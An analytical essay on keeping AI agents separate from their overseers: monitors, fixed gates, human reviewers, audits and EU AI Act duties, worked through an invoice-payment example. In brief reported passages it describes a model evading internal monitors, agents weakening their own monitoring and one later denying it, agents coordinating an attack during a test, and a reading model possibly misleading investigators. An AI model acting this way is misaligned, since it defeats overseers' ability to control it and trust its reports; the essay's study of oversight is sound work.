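In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger system for training and testing the company's most capable models. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

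That is a good default because doubt leads to a pause, but it is slow for software. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so the work could continue for an hour before anyone stops it. An agent that paid an invoice every ten seconds would pay 360 invoices in that hour. A monitor like this can't replace a gate for actions that nobody can undo.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI told reporters that it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A smaller company that runs its own monitor would have to decide which work is worth paying to monitor.

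### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Fixed rules are cheap as well as predictable. Jing's gate needed no calls to a language model, while the three models cost an average of 22 cents per decision. The gate's answer also doesn't depend on which model made the request, so replacing the agent's model doesn't change the limit. But a fixed rule can't check what a payment is for, so the mistaken invoice for 9,000 euros passes.

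A monitor built on a language model can compare the agent's actions with the task it was given. It might detect that the three invoices for 9,000 euros belong to one order, or that the agent has started opening files unrelated to invoices, even if no rule covers either.

How much a monitor detects depends partly on what it can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors limited to its actions and final answers. That advantage may shrink, because part of Astra's reasoning no longer takes the form of ordinary language, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to, and that the company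 found such evasion mostly in tests designed to provoke it. Neither problem weakens a fixed gate, because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

A monitor may also share the agent's errors, particularly if both use the same model. In a comment under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone writing from OpenAI's side defends using the most powerful models as the main monitors, and says OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. This should help somewhat, but all of those monitors come from one company. Another comment in the discussion points out that a small model trained from a larger one may inherit its faults.

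False alarms are a further difficulty on long tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly raises an alarm on one step in 1,000, and these mistakes are independent. Over the 3,100 tool calls of the earlier orchestration example, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999³¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

False alarms would stop nearly every run at least once. At one false alarm in 10,000 steps, they would stop about 27 percent of runs. A monitor that judges the whole trajectory can avoid some of these stops because it sees each step in context, but its developers will still feel pressure to make it less sensitive. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. The company says this doesn't weaken the safeguards, but it hasn't published the numbers outsiders would need to check that claim.

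Rules and monitors are most useful together, because they tend to miss different things. In Jing's tests, the rules missed some differently worded requests that a model could understand, and the models accepted some wording that had no effect on the rules. Jing proposes combining them but did not test the combination.

Suppose that in the invoice example, fixed rules catch 12 of the agent's 20 bad payments per 1,000, leaving 8. If a monitor then checks what the rules let through and misses 60 percent of the bad payments, about 5 get through, compared with 8 for the rules alone and 12 for the monitor alone. But the bad payments that get past the rules may also be the hardest to judge. If the monitor misses 90 percent of them, about 7 get through, and the company is paying for a monitor that stops only about one more bad payment per 1,000 payments.

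Like the orchestrator, the monitor can hold any payment, but it should not be able to release one that the gate has refused. Otherwise, anything that misled the monitor would also defeat the limit. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's settings or log. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring and that one of them later denied having done so. A company can catch a false denial like that only if it has a record the agent could not change.

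## Whether human review remains a separate check

Gates and monitors pass their hardest cases to a person, such as the reviewer who approves payments above 10,000 euros. The separation between acting and overseeing then depends on how well the reviewer can do that job.

### Four conditions for an independent reviewer

A person can oversee an agent independently only if she gets evidence in time to act, and some of it comes from sources other than the agent. She also has to understand the work well enough to recognise a mistake, have enough time to review the evidence, and be able to stop the action. If any of these is missing, she can still approve the action, but her approval adds little as a separate check.

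The invoice reviewer meets the first condition if she receives the original invoice and the warehouse's delivery record along with the payment request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much such evidence helps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that has an ordinary name but contains rows copied from the invoices.

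| What the volunteer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

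In this design, the log comes from a separate recorder, never from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each of the fuller displays.

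The reviewer probably understands most invoices because she has handled them for years. She may not understand a pricing formula in a construction contract, in which case she can only repeat the agent's conclusion. A practical test of her review is whether she could have worked out the answer without the agent.

She can stop payments above 10,000 euros, but not the smaller ones, which she sees only afterwards. Her power is also limited if she can refuse only one payment at a time, because refusing an invoice over an unjustified price increase doesn't prevent the agent from requesting the same price next month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use agents to write software, recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

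### How long a full review takes

The month-end run in the orchestration example made 3,100 tool calls. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all takes

3,100 × 30 seconds = 93,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

or more than three working days. Thirty seconds is a little less than the volunteers needed with the fuller displays, so the estimate is not inflated.

The company could instead have her review a random tenth of the actions, or only the irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, the run would contain about 25 such actions.

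| What she reviews | Actions | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,100 | 26 hours |
| A random tenth | 310 | 2.6 hours |
| Irreversible actions only | 25 | 12.5 minutes |

A 10 percent sample will miss a single bad payment nine times out of ten, but it is much better at revealing repeated mistakes. If the same error affects 31 of the 3,100 actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 percent, though the reviewer still has to recognise the error.

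Reviewing only irreversible actions gives the reviewer time to check each one properly. At ten minutes each, the 25 would take her just over four hours. But Anthropic had its own model classify the tool calls, and about half of them were for software engineering, where people can undo most changes. An invoice agent makes payments, which are harder to undo. If 300 of the 3,100 calls are payments, spending ten minutes on each would take 50 hours, so the company still needs a threshold such as the 10,000-euro limit. Reversible steps matter too, because someone can correct a wrong entry in the supplier register but can't always recover the payment that relied on it.

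Reviewers have time to combine the two checks. If 40 payments exceed the limit, spending five minutes on each before the money leaves and reviewing the random tenth afterwards takes about six hours in total.

### What developers do in practice

Software developers have more experience overseeing agents than almost anyone else. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

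The developers' oversight took four forms. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the result, which they had to do again each time the agent revised it. (The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the division partly reflects their questions.)

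Developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

The developers also relied on four shortcuts when reviewing results. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes.

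Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read. That is fair to the developers, but each shortcut gives up one of the conditions for independent review. A reviewer who relies on the plan has only the agent's evidence, and one who trusts the agent in an unfamiliar area doesn't understand enough to check its work. Tests are the best of the four shortcuts, provided the agent didn't write them.

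The developers in this study mostly delegated small tasks, which were easy to leave unwatched. Agents now work for much longer. A year later, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and again found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired.

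### Approving, interrupting and automating

The same drift appears in usage data on a larger scale. Anthropic found that new users of its programming tool Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

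Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These interruptions help finish the work and may have little to do with preventing harm. Some form of human involvement also accompanied 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones.

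Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most requests are harmless. The same users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they exercise judgement when a question seems worth the effort.

In an experiment on how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. They caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

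The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

The testers had no real project to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default setting. The result is also about people who click through a stream of requests, not a reviewer who receives 40 large payments with the original documents. Still, it is a strong reason not to send her hundreds of harmless lookups as well.

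Automated checks are typically weak at judging whether a user has consented to an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The person who gave the instruction knows better than any monitor what they consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

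### How overseeing wears down the overseer

A reviewer who meets all four conditions today may not meet them in two years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening. They are then least prepared for the rare emergency in which they have to step in.

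Later automation research found that people who only watch a process lose track of its current state, which makes it hard for them to take over. It also found that people tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own view.

The reviewer at the invoice company used to know which suppliers bill separately for freight because she processed their invoices herself. After two years of approving the agent's work, she may no longer notice when a freight charge appears twice, and her successor may never have learned which suppliers bill that way.

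The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its evidence on lost skills comes largely from older automation and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and none of the studies described here followed people reviewing agents for years. The drop from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers shows fading attention within a session, not lost skill. The developer study supports part of the argument, but it is not fully independent because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

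The proposed remedies mostly apply older research to agents. Some make the reviewer think at the right moment, for example by having her record her own decision before seeing the agent's. Others protect her attention by grouping related actions and leaving mechanical checks to software. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. They can also have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

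That last remedy would be especially useful to the invoice company. If the reviewer processed 50 invoices a month unaided, she would keep her skill, and the company could use her answers as a sample to measure the errors the agent makes before review.

The company could also plant errors to measure how often the reviewer catches them. If she catches 8 of 20 planted bad invoices, her estimated detection rate is 40 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 22 to 61 percent. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge staff.

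One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she has to keep in mind. Practice may help her do this, but not if her job is mainly to approve actions.

### Specifying the work beforehand

If people can't follow every action, they could put more of their effort into deciding what the agent should do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of this approach. It argues that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harms.

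One example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash in the diary. Over a week, most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have endorsed this pattern, and could not detect it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent write a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when the agent must ask her. After a period of work, she inspects the results, revises the agenda and starts the next round. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the agenda might rank correct payment above early-payment discounts and require the agent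 to refer any change of bank details to a person.

In this account, whoever sets the agenda must explain and justify the outcome even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. This is fairer than blaming an overseer who never had a real chance to prevent the harm. Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become a ritual that only looks like control. They say organisations should postpone using a system that can't support real control.

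They test none of this, but an experiment bears on whether people will commit themselves in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and a second handled only the actions an automated check referred to them. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

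The group with rules stopped about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 54 percent for the group with the automated check and 60 percent for the group that had to approve each action. People in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group. The four broad categories are also much cruder than the agenda Baum and colleagues have in mind.

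Still, writing a specification moves judgement earlier only if its writers decide something in advance. They do when they write "never pay an account that isn't in the register", but "ask above 10,000 euros" leaves the decision for later.

### Whether the author of the rules can judge the result

Suppose the finance manager writes the invoice agent's agenda and inspects its work at the end of each month. She can independently judge whether the agent followed her rules if she sees the original documents, but she is much less able to judge whether the rules were right, because she wrote them.

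For example, she might write a rule that lets the agent accept any price increase within the contract's limit, forgetting that suppliers must also give 60 days' notice. The agent then pays several increases that came without notice. When she reviews the payments, she approves them because they all follow her rule and she still doesn't remember the notice period. Her errors in reviewing the payments are almost perfectly correlated with her errors in writing the rule.

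As a partial answer, Baum and colleagues want the inspector to compare results with what she would endorse on reflection, as well as with what she wrote. That works for the professor, who recognises the neglected students as a problem once she sees the pattern, but not for the manager, because nothing in the pattern looks wrong to her. They also want people affected by the agent to be able to challenge its actions, and those people may know something the author doesn't. A student who can't get a meeting will notice before the professor does, but a supplier who was paid too much has little reason to complain.

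The separation is even weaker if the agent helps write the specification, as happened when the developers drafted plans with their agents. If the invoice agent proposes the rule about price increases and the manager accepts it, the agent has shaped the standard she will use to judge its work.

The author knows what she meant, which automated checks tend to get wrong, so the company should let her settle questions about her intentions. It should also have a colleague who didn't write the rules compare a sample of payments with the contracts.

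### Stopping an action and answering for it

*When Agents Act Unwatched* calls the wider problem a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent is more useful when it needs less supervision, but people then depend more on the permissions, records and checkpoints that replace that supervision. If those are poor, people have to check the agent's actions afterwards, when they may no longer be able to change anything.

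The paper looks for these arrangements in 46 research papers and 17 other public sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. Besides the few independent checkers already mentioned, it counts how many sources clearly describe each of the following:

| Arrangement | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
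| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one source described a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general, not agents. One person did most of the coding, and the sources were chosen for their technical detail. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The counts therefore measure only what developers and researchers describe in public.

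The paper's most useful distinction is that "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." The invoice reviewer can stop a bad payment. But if the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's valid invoice, the reviewer never sees the case, because the gate only checks outgoing payments. The company's log may record every step, but the supplier can't read it and may not know that an agent made the decision.

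To get an answer, the supplier needs a reference number for the rejection, the reason for it, and the name of someone who can reopen the case. That person must be able to find the agent's record from the number and order the payment. The company also has to keep the record long enough for the supplier to notice that the money hasn't arrived, which could take a month or two.

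## Dividing authority among firms, outside inspectors and the state

The supplier whose invoice was wrongly rejected depends on the company to find the mistake and pay. The company has little reason to hurry, since it keeps the money in the meantime. It set up its gate, log and reviewer to protect itself from a faulty agent, and all three can work as intended while the supplier goes unpaid.

Technical separation limits what the agent can do to its overseer, but the owner of both can still change the oversight. The finance director can quickly have an engineer raise the 10,000-euro limit, which the agent can't do itself. She can also shorten the time the company keeps its log, or replace a reviewer who refuses too many payments. Any of these changes could be a sensible business decision, but nobody outside the company would know about it.

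AI developers are in the same position when they supply both a model and its monitor. If a developer reports that its monitor caught most of the misbehaviour, outsiders have to trust the figure. Sawaf would move the judgement into a layer of software that the company doesn't control. A less drastic option is to let the company run the daily checks and give somebody else the authority to inspect them.

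### Three places for authority

That authority could go to an internal audit function, an outsider under contract or a public regulator.

| | Internal audit | Contracted outsider | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The board, often through an audit committee | The company | The state |
| What it can see | In principle, everything the company holds | What the contract allows | What the law lets it demand |
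| What it can stop | Usually nothing directly, but it can alert the board | Usually nothing, but it can refuse to certify | Depending on the law, a practice or a whole product |

An internal audit department checks the rest of the company and reports to the board instead of to the managers it audits. At the invoice company, an internal auditor could compare the log with the bank statement, read the agent's notes and find out who raised the limit. She has the best access of the three and knows the systems. She is a good check on a finance director who hides a problem from the board, but a poor one on a board that would prefer not to hear about it. The supplier can't ask her for help, because she works for the company.

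An outside firm has less to fear from the finance director and has seen how other companies run their agents. But the company chooses the firm, pays it and decides what it may examine. The firm's main power is to withhold its approval, and that matters only if a bank, an insurer or a customer requires the approval.

The company can't dismiss a regulator, and a regulator can demand records the company would rather keep private. But the regulator usually knows less about the company than the company itself or outside inspectors do, and it has many other companies to watch. It can also enforce only legal duties, so some harmful practices can fall outside its powers.

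### The METR and Redwood inquiry

An inquiry into OpenAI shows how much a company can disclose to outsiders or withhold from them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face during a test. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry.

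On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested one of them, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to assemble the data. The first set had only about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out its limitations, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and METR estimates that the final data covered a little over 90 percent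 of the agents' activity on their main channel.

The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably want answered, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's planned repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

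OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its work relies on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some decisions about wording and redaction, although METR stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

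The investigators also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so they had agents running that model do much of the reading. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

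OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders access, and the public learned much more as a result. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company can refuse this access unless the law requires it.

### What European law requires of high-risk systems

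The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing among job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Three of the duties are directly relevant to separating agents from their overseers.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can interpret its output, override that output and stop the system.

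Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months, which would give the unpaid supplier enough time to notice and complain.

The third duty concerns substantial modifications, which are changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Such a change can force a new assessment, according to the law firm Bristows. Citing *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Bristows says an agent's adaptation is unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and assessed that kind of adaptation, such as choosing tools from a documented catalogue. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

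None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even then, the rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system is high-risk under the list of uses only if its intended purpose matches one of them, and paying suppliers is not on the list. If the company also had the agent rank job applicants, it would need human oversight and logs for that work, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to let an outsider check the agent's payments.

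Under the regulation's transitional rule, a high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers decide when to redesign ordinary software, but an agent that rearranges its own workflow in 2028 might come under the Act without anyone deciding that it should. The rule refers to "significant changes in their designs" without specifying whether changes that a system makes to itself count.

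### The Commission's powers over models and their makers

The postponement does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out. These models can do many kinds of task, and most agents run on them. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

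Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so the regulator could ask about matters that the invited investigators could not.

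In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that this kind of testing falls under an exemption for research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

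The July regulation also makes the AI Office the only authority that supervises a system under the Act when the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and for some systems from banks and police forces. The AI Office can order the company to give access to the system, explain how it works and preserve data. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, although they need a court's permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses, and add a penalty for each day the refusal continues.

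The AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors. Such an auditor could have a contractor's technical skill without depending on the audited company for access or future contracts, which comes close to the highest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The office can already enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, but it has few rules on agents' oversight to enforce with these powers until the duties on human oversight and logging start in December 2027.

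Supervision is more divided when a company builds an agent on someone else's model, because the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the agent. It may take both authorities to find a fault caused by the way the model and the agent work together.

### Agents that create sub-agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically counts as an AI system and contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help classify it as posing systemic risk, in which case the provider must also manage the risks of the model's use in agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

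The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 that treat connected agents as a single system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A company couldn't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by splitting a hiring decision among five sub-agents that each handle a harmless-looking part. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

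This works better for a system that people deliberately split up than for one that grows by itself. Suppose the invoice company tells its orchestrator to find out why deliveries go missing, and the orchestrator creates a sub-agent that ranks warehouse workers by their mistakes. The Act lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use. But it classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider has to assess before putting the system into use, and here no person intended to evaluate workers. The company would have a hard time showing that it had foreseen the sub-agent, and the authority might find it hard to prove that anyone intended the sub-agent's purpose.

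*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a more practical approach, advising providers to list every external action an agent can take, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This works for any number of sub-agents, as long as new ones can't gain powers that aren't on the list. If the orchestrator can create sub-agents only from approved templates, and none of these allows access to personnel files, it is much less likely to end up ranking workers.

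### The United States and Singapore

American rules leave more of this to companies. US regulators' April 2026 guidance for banks excludes agentic AI, so a bank that uses an agent to approve payments can't take its controls from it, although the bank's other legal duties still apply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents. Standards can give auditors something definite to test against, but they usually bind a company only when a law or a contract adopts them.

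Singapore's voluntary framework covers agents directly. It can help companies that want to separate their agents from the systems that oversee them, but it can't require any company to do so. An unpaid supplier in Singapore would have to rely on ordinary law.

### When AI may help to govern

Internal auditors, contractors and regulators all have more to read than people can manage, as the METR inquiry showed, and they will be tempted to hand some of the work to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which controls public agencies.

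A legislature creates an agency to regulate something like air pollution because the agency's staff will know more about it. But the legislature can't easily tell whether the agency is doing a good job, and the agency may start to pursue its own aims or those of the industry it regulates. People who delegate governance to AI face the same two difficulties. Caputo still thinks some delegation is necessary, because regulators will need AI to keep up with AI. He also points out that a legislature that tried to do all its agencies' work itself would no longer function as a legislature.

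Caputo would delegate specific, limited tasks to AI. An AI could propose the level of risk at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. It could also divide the time of a limited number of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, among many possible dangers, but it would have to explain its choices and get human approval for large shifts. For the most serious matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, he suggests that people might have to design the rules, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI that does.

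The instructions must contain what American courts call an "intelligible principle", a purpose clear enough to guide the agency's decisions. At the invoice company, "choose 300 payments to audit so that we find the costliest errors" would probably qualify, but "look after our payments" would not. On major questions, the courts require the legislature to be especially explicit about what it is delegating.

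US courts also no longer defer to agencies' own reading of the laws that give them power. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 because it decided that deference gave agencies too much freedom. By analogy, if it is unclear whether the company's AI auditor may read personnel files, someone other than the auditor should decide.

Caputo's proposals for review rely on procedure. A judge may not know whether a pollution limit is correct, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons instead of inventing better ones later. Agencies must also notify the people a new rule would affect and consider their comments. Caputo thinks AI systems that help make rules should likewise consider human comments, because affected people often know things that the rule-maker doesn't, as when a supplier knows that its goods arrived.

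Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems in AI governance, but he doesn't name a particular mismatch. The most serious one is probably that an AI's stated reasons are weaker evidence of how it reached a decision than an agency's are. An agency's decision leaves months of memos, drafts and objections by different officials, some of whom would lose their jobs for lying and some of whom might talk to a journalist. It is difficult to invent a false record that fits all of this. A language model can write a fluent defence of either of two opposite decisions in seconds, and its written reasoning may omit what led to its choice. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons are complete and sensible could approve either decision.

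Caputo expects AI to have the advantage here eventually, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and read its reasoning in ways they can't with an official. That may prove true, but OpenAI's newest models have become harder to monitor in this respect. For now, reviewers should give most weight to reasons they can confirm elsewhere. For example, if the AI auditor's stated reason for choosing a supplier is that the supplier's bank details had changed, a person can check the register.

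### AgentCity

Caputo wants people to set the terms under which AI helps to govern. In *AgentCity*, an April 2026 paper from the NetX Foundation, Ruan and Zhang propose letting agents write many of the rules. They focus on agents that have different owners and work together on the open internet. If the invoice company's agent deals with the agents of 50 suppliers, no single company can inspect or direct them all.

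The design divides power among agents, software and people. Agents write the working rules as smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The contracts are stored on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and anyone can read. Ruan and Zhang's main idea is that people can read the rules agents produce, even though they can't see how agents reason.

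| Branch | What it does | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation (agents) | Divides up the work and sets budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Performance data, but not the internal state of work in progress |
| Execution (software) | Runs the work under those rules | The terms of the rules, but not the debate behind them |
| Adjudication (people) | Freezes work, penalises owners and amends the basic rules | The audit trail and the voting record |

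A proposed rule needs at least five agents as sponsors. The agents receive evidence about past performance, debate for up to three rounds and then rank all the options. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60 percent must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is adopted. Software then checks the adopted rule against basic rules that people wrote and no agent can change, such as budget limits. If the rule passes, one of the system's own agents fills in an approved program template, and a final check confirms that the program matches what the agents voted for.

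Agents then bid for the work. With the default settings, each bid receives a score:

score = 0.6 × (reputation × fit) + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

Fit measures how well the agent's abilities match the task. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, and an agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a perfect fit bids 60 euros. Its score is 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64. New agents start with a reputation of 0.5, so an equally suitable newcomer would have to bid less than 15 euros to win. This rewards reliable work but makes it hard for newcomers to build a reputation.

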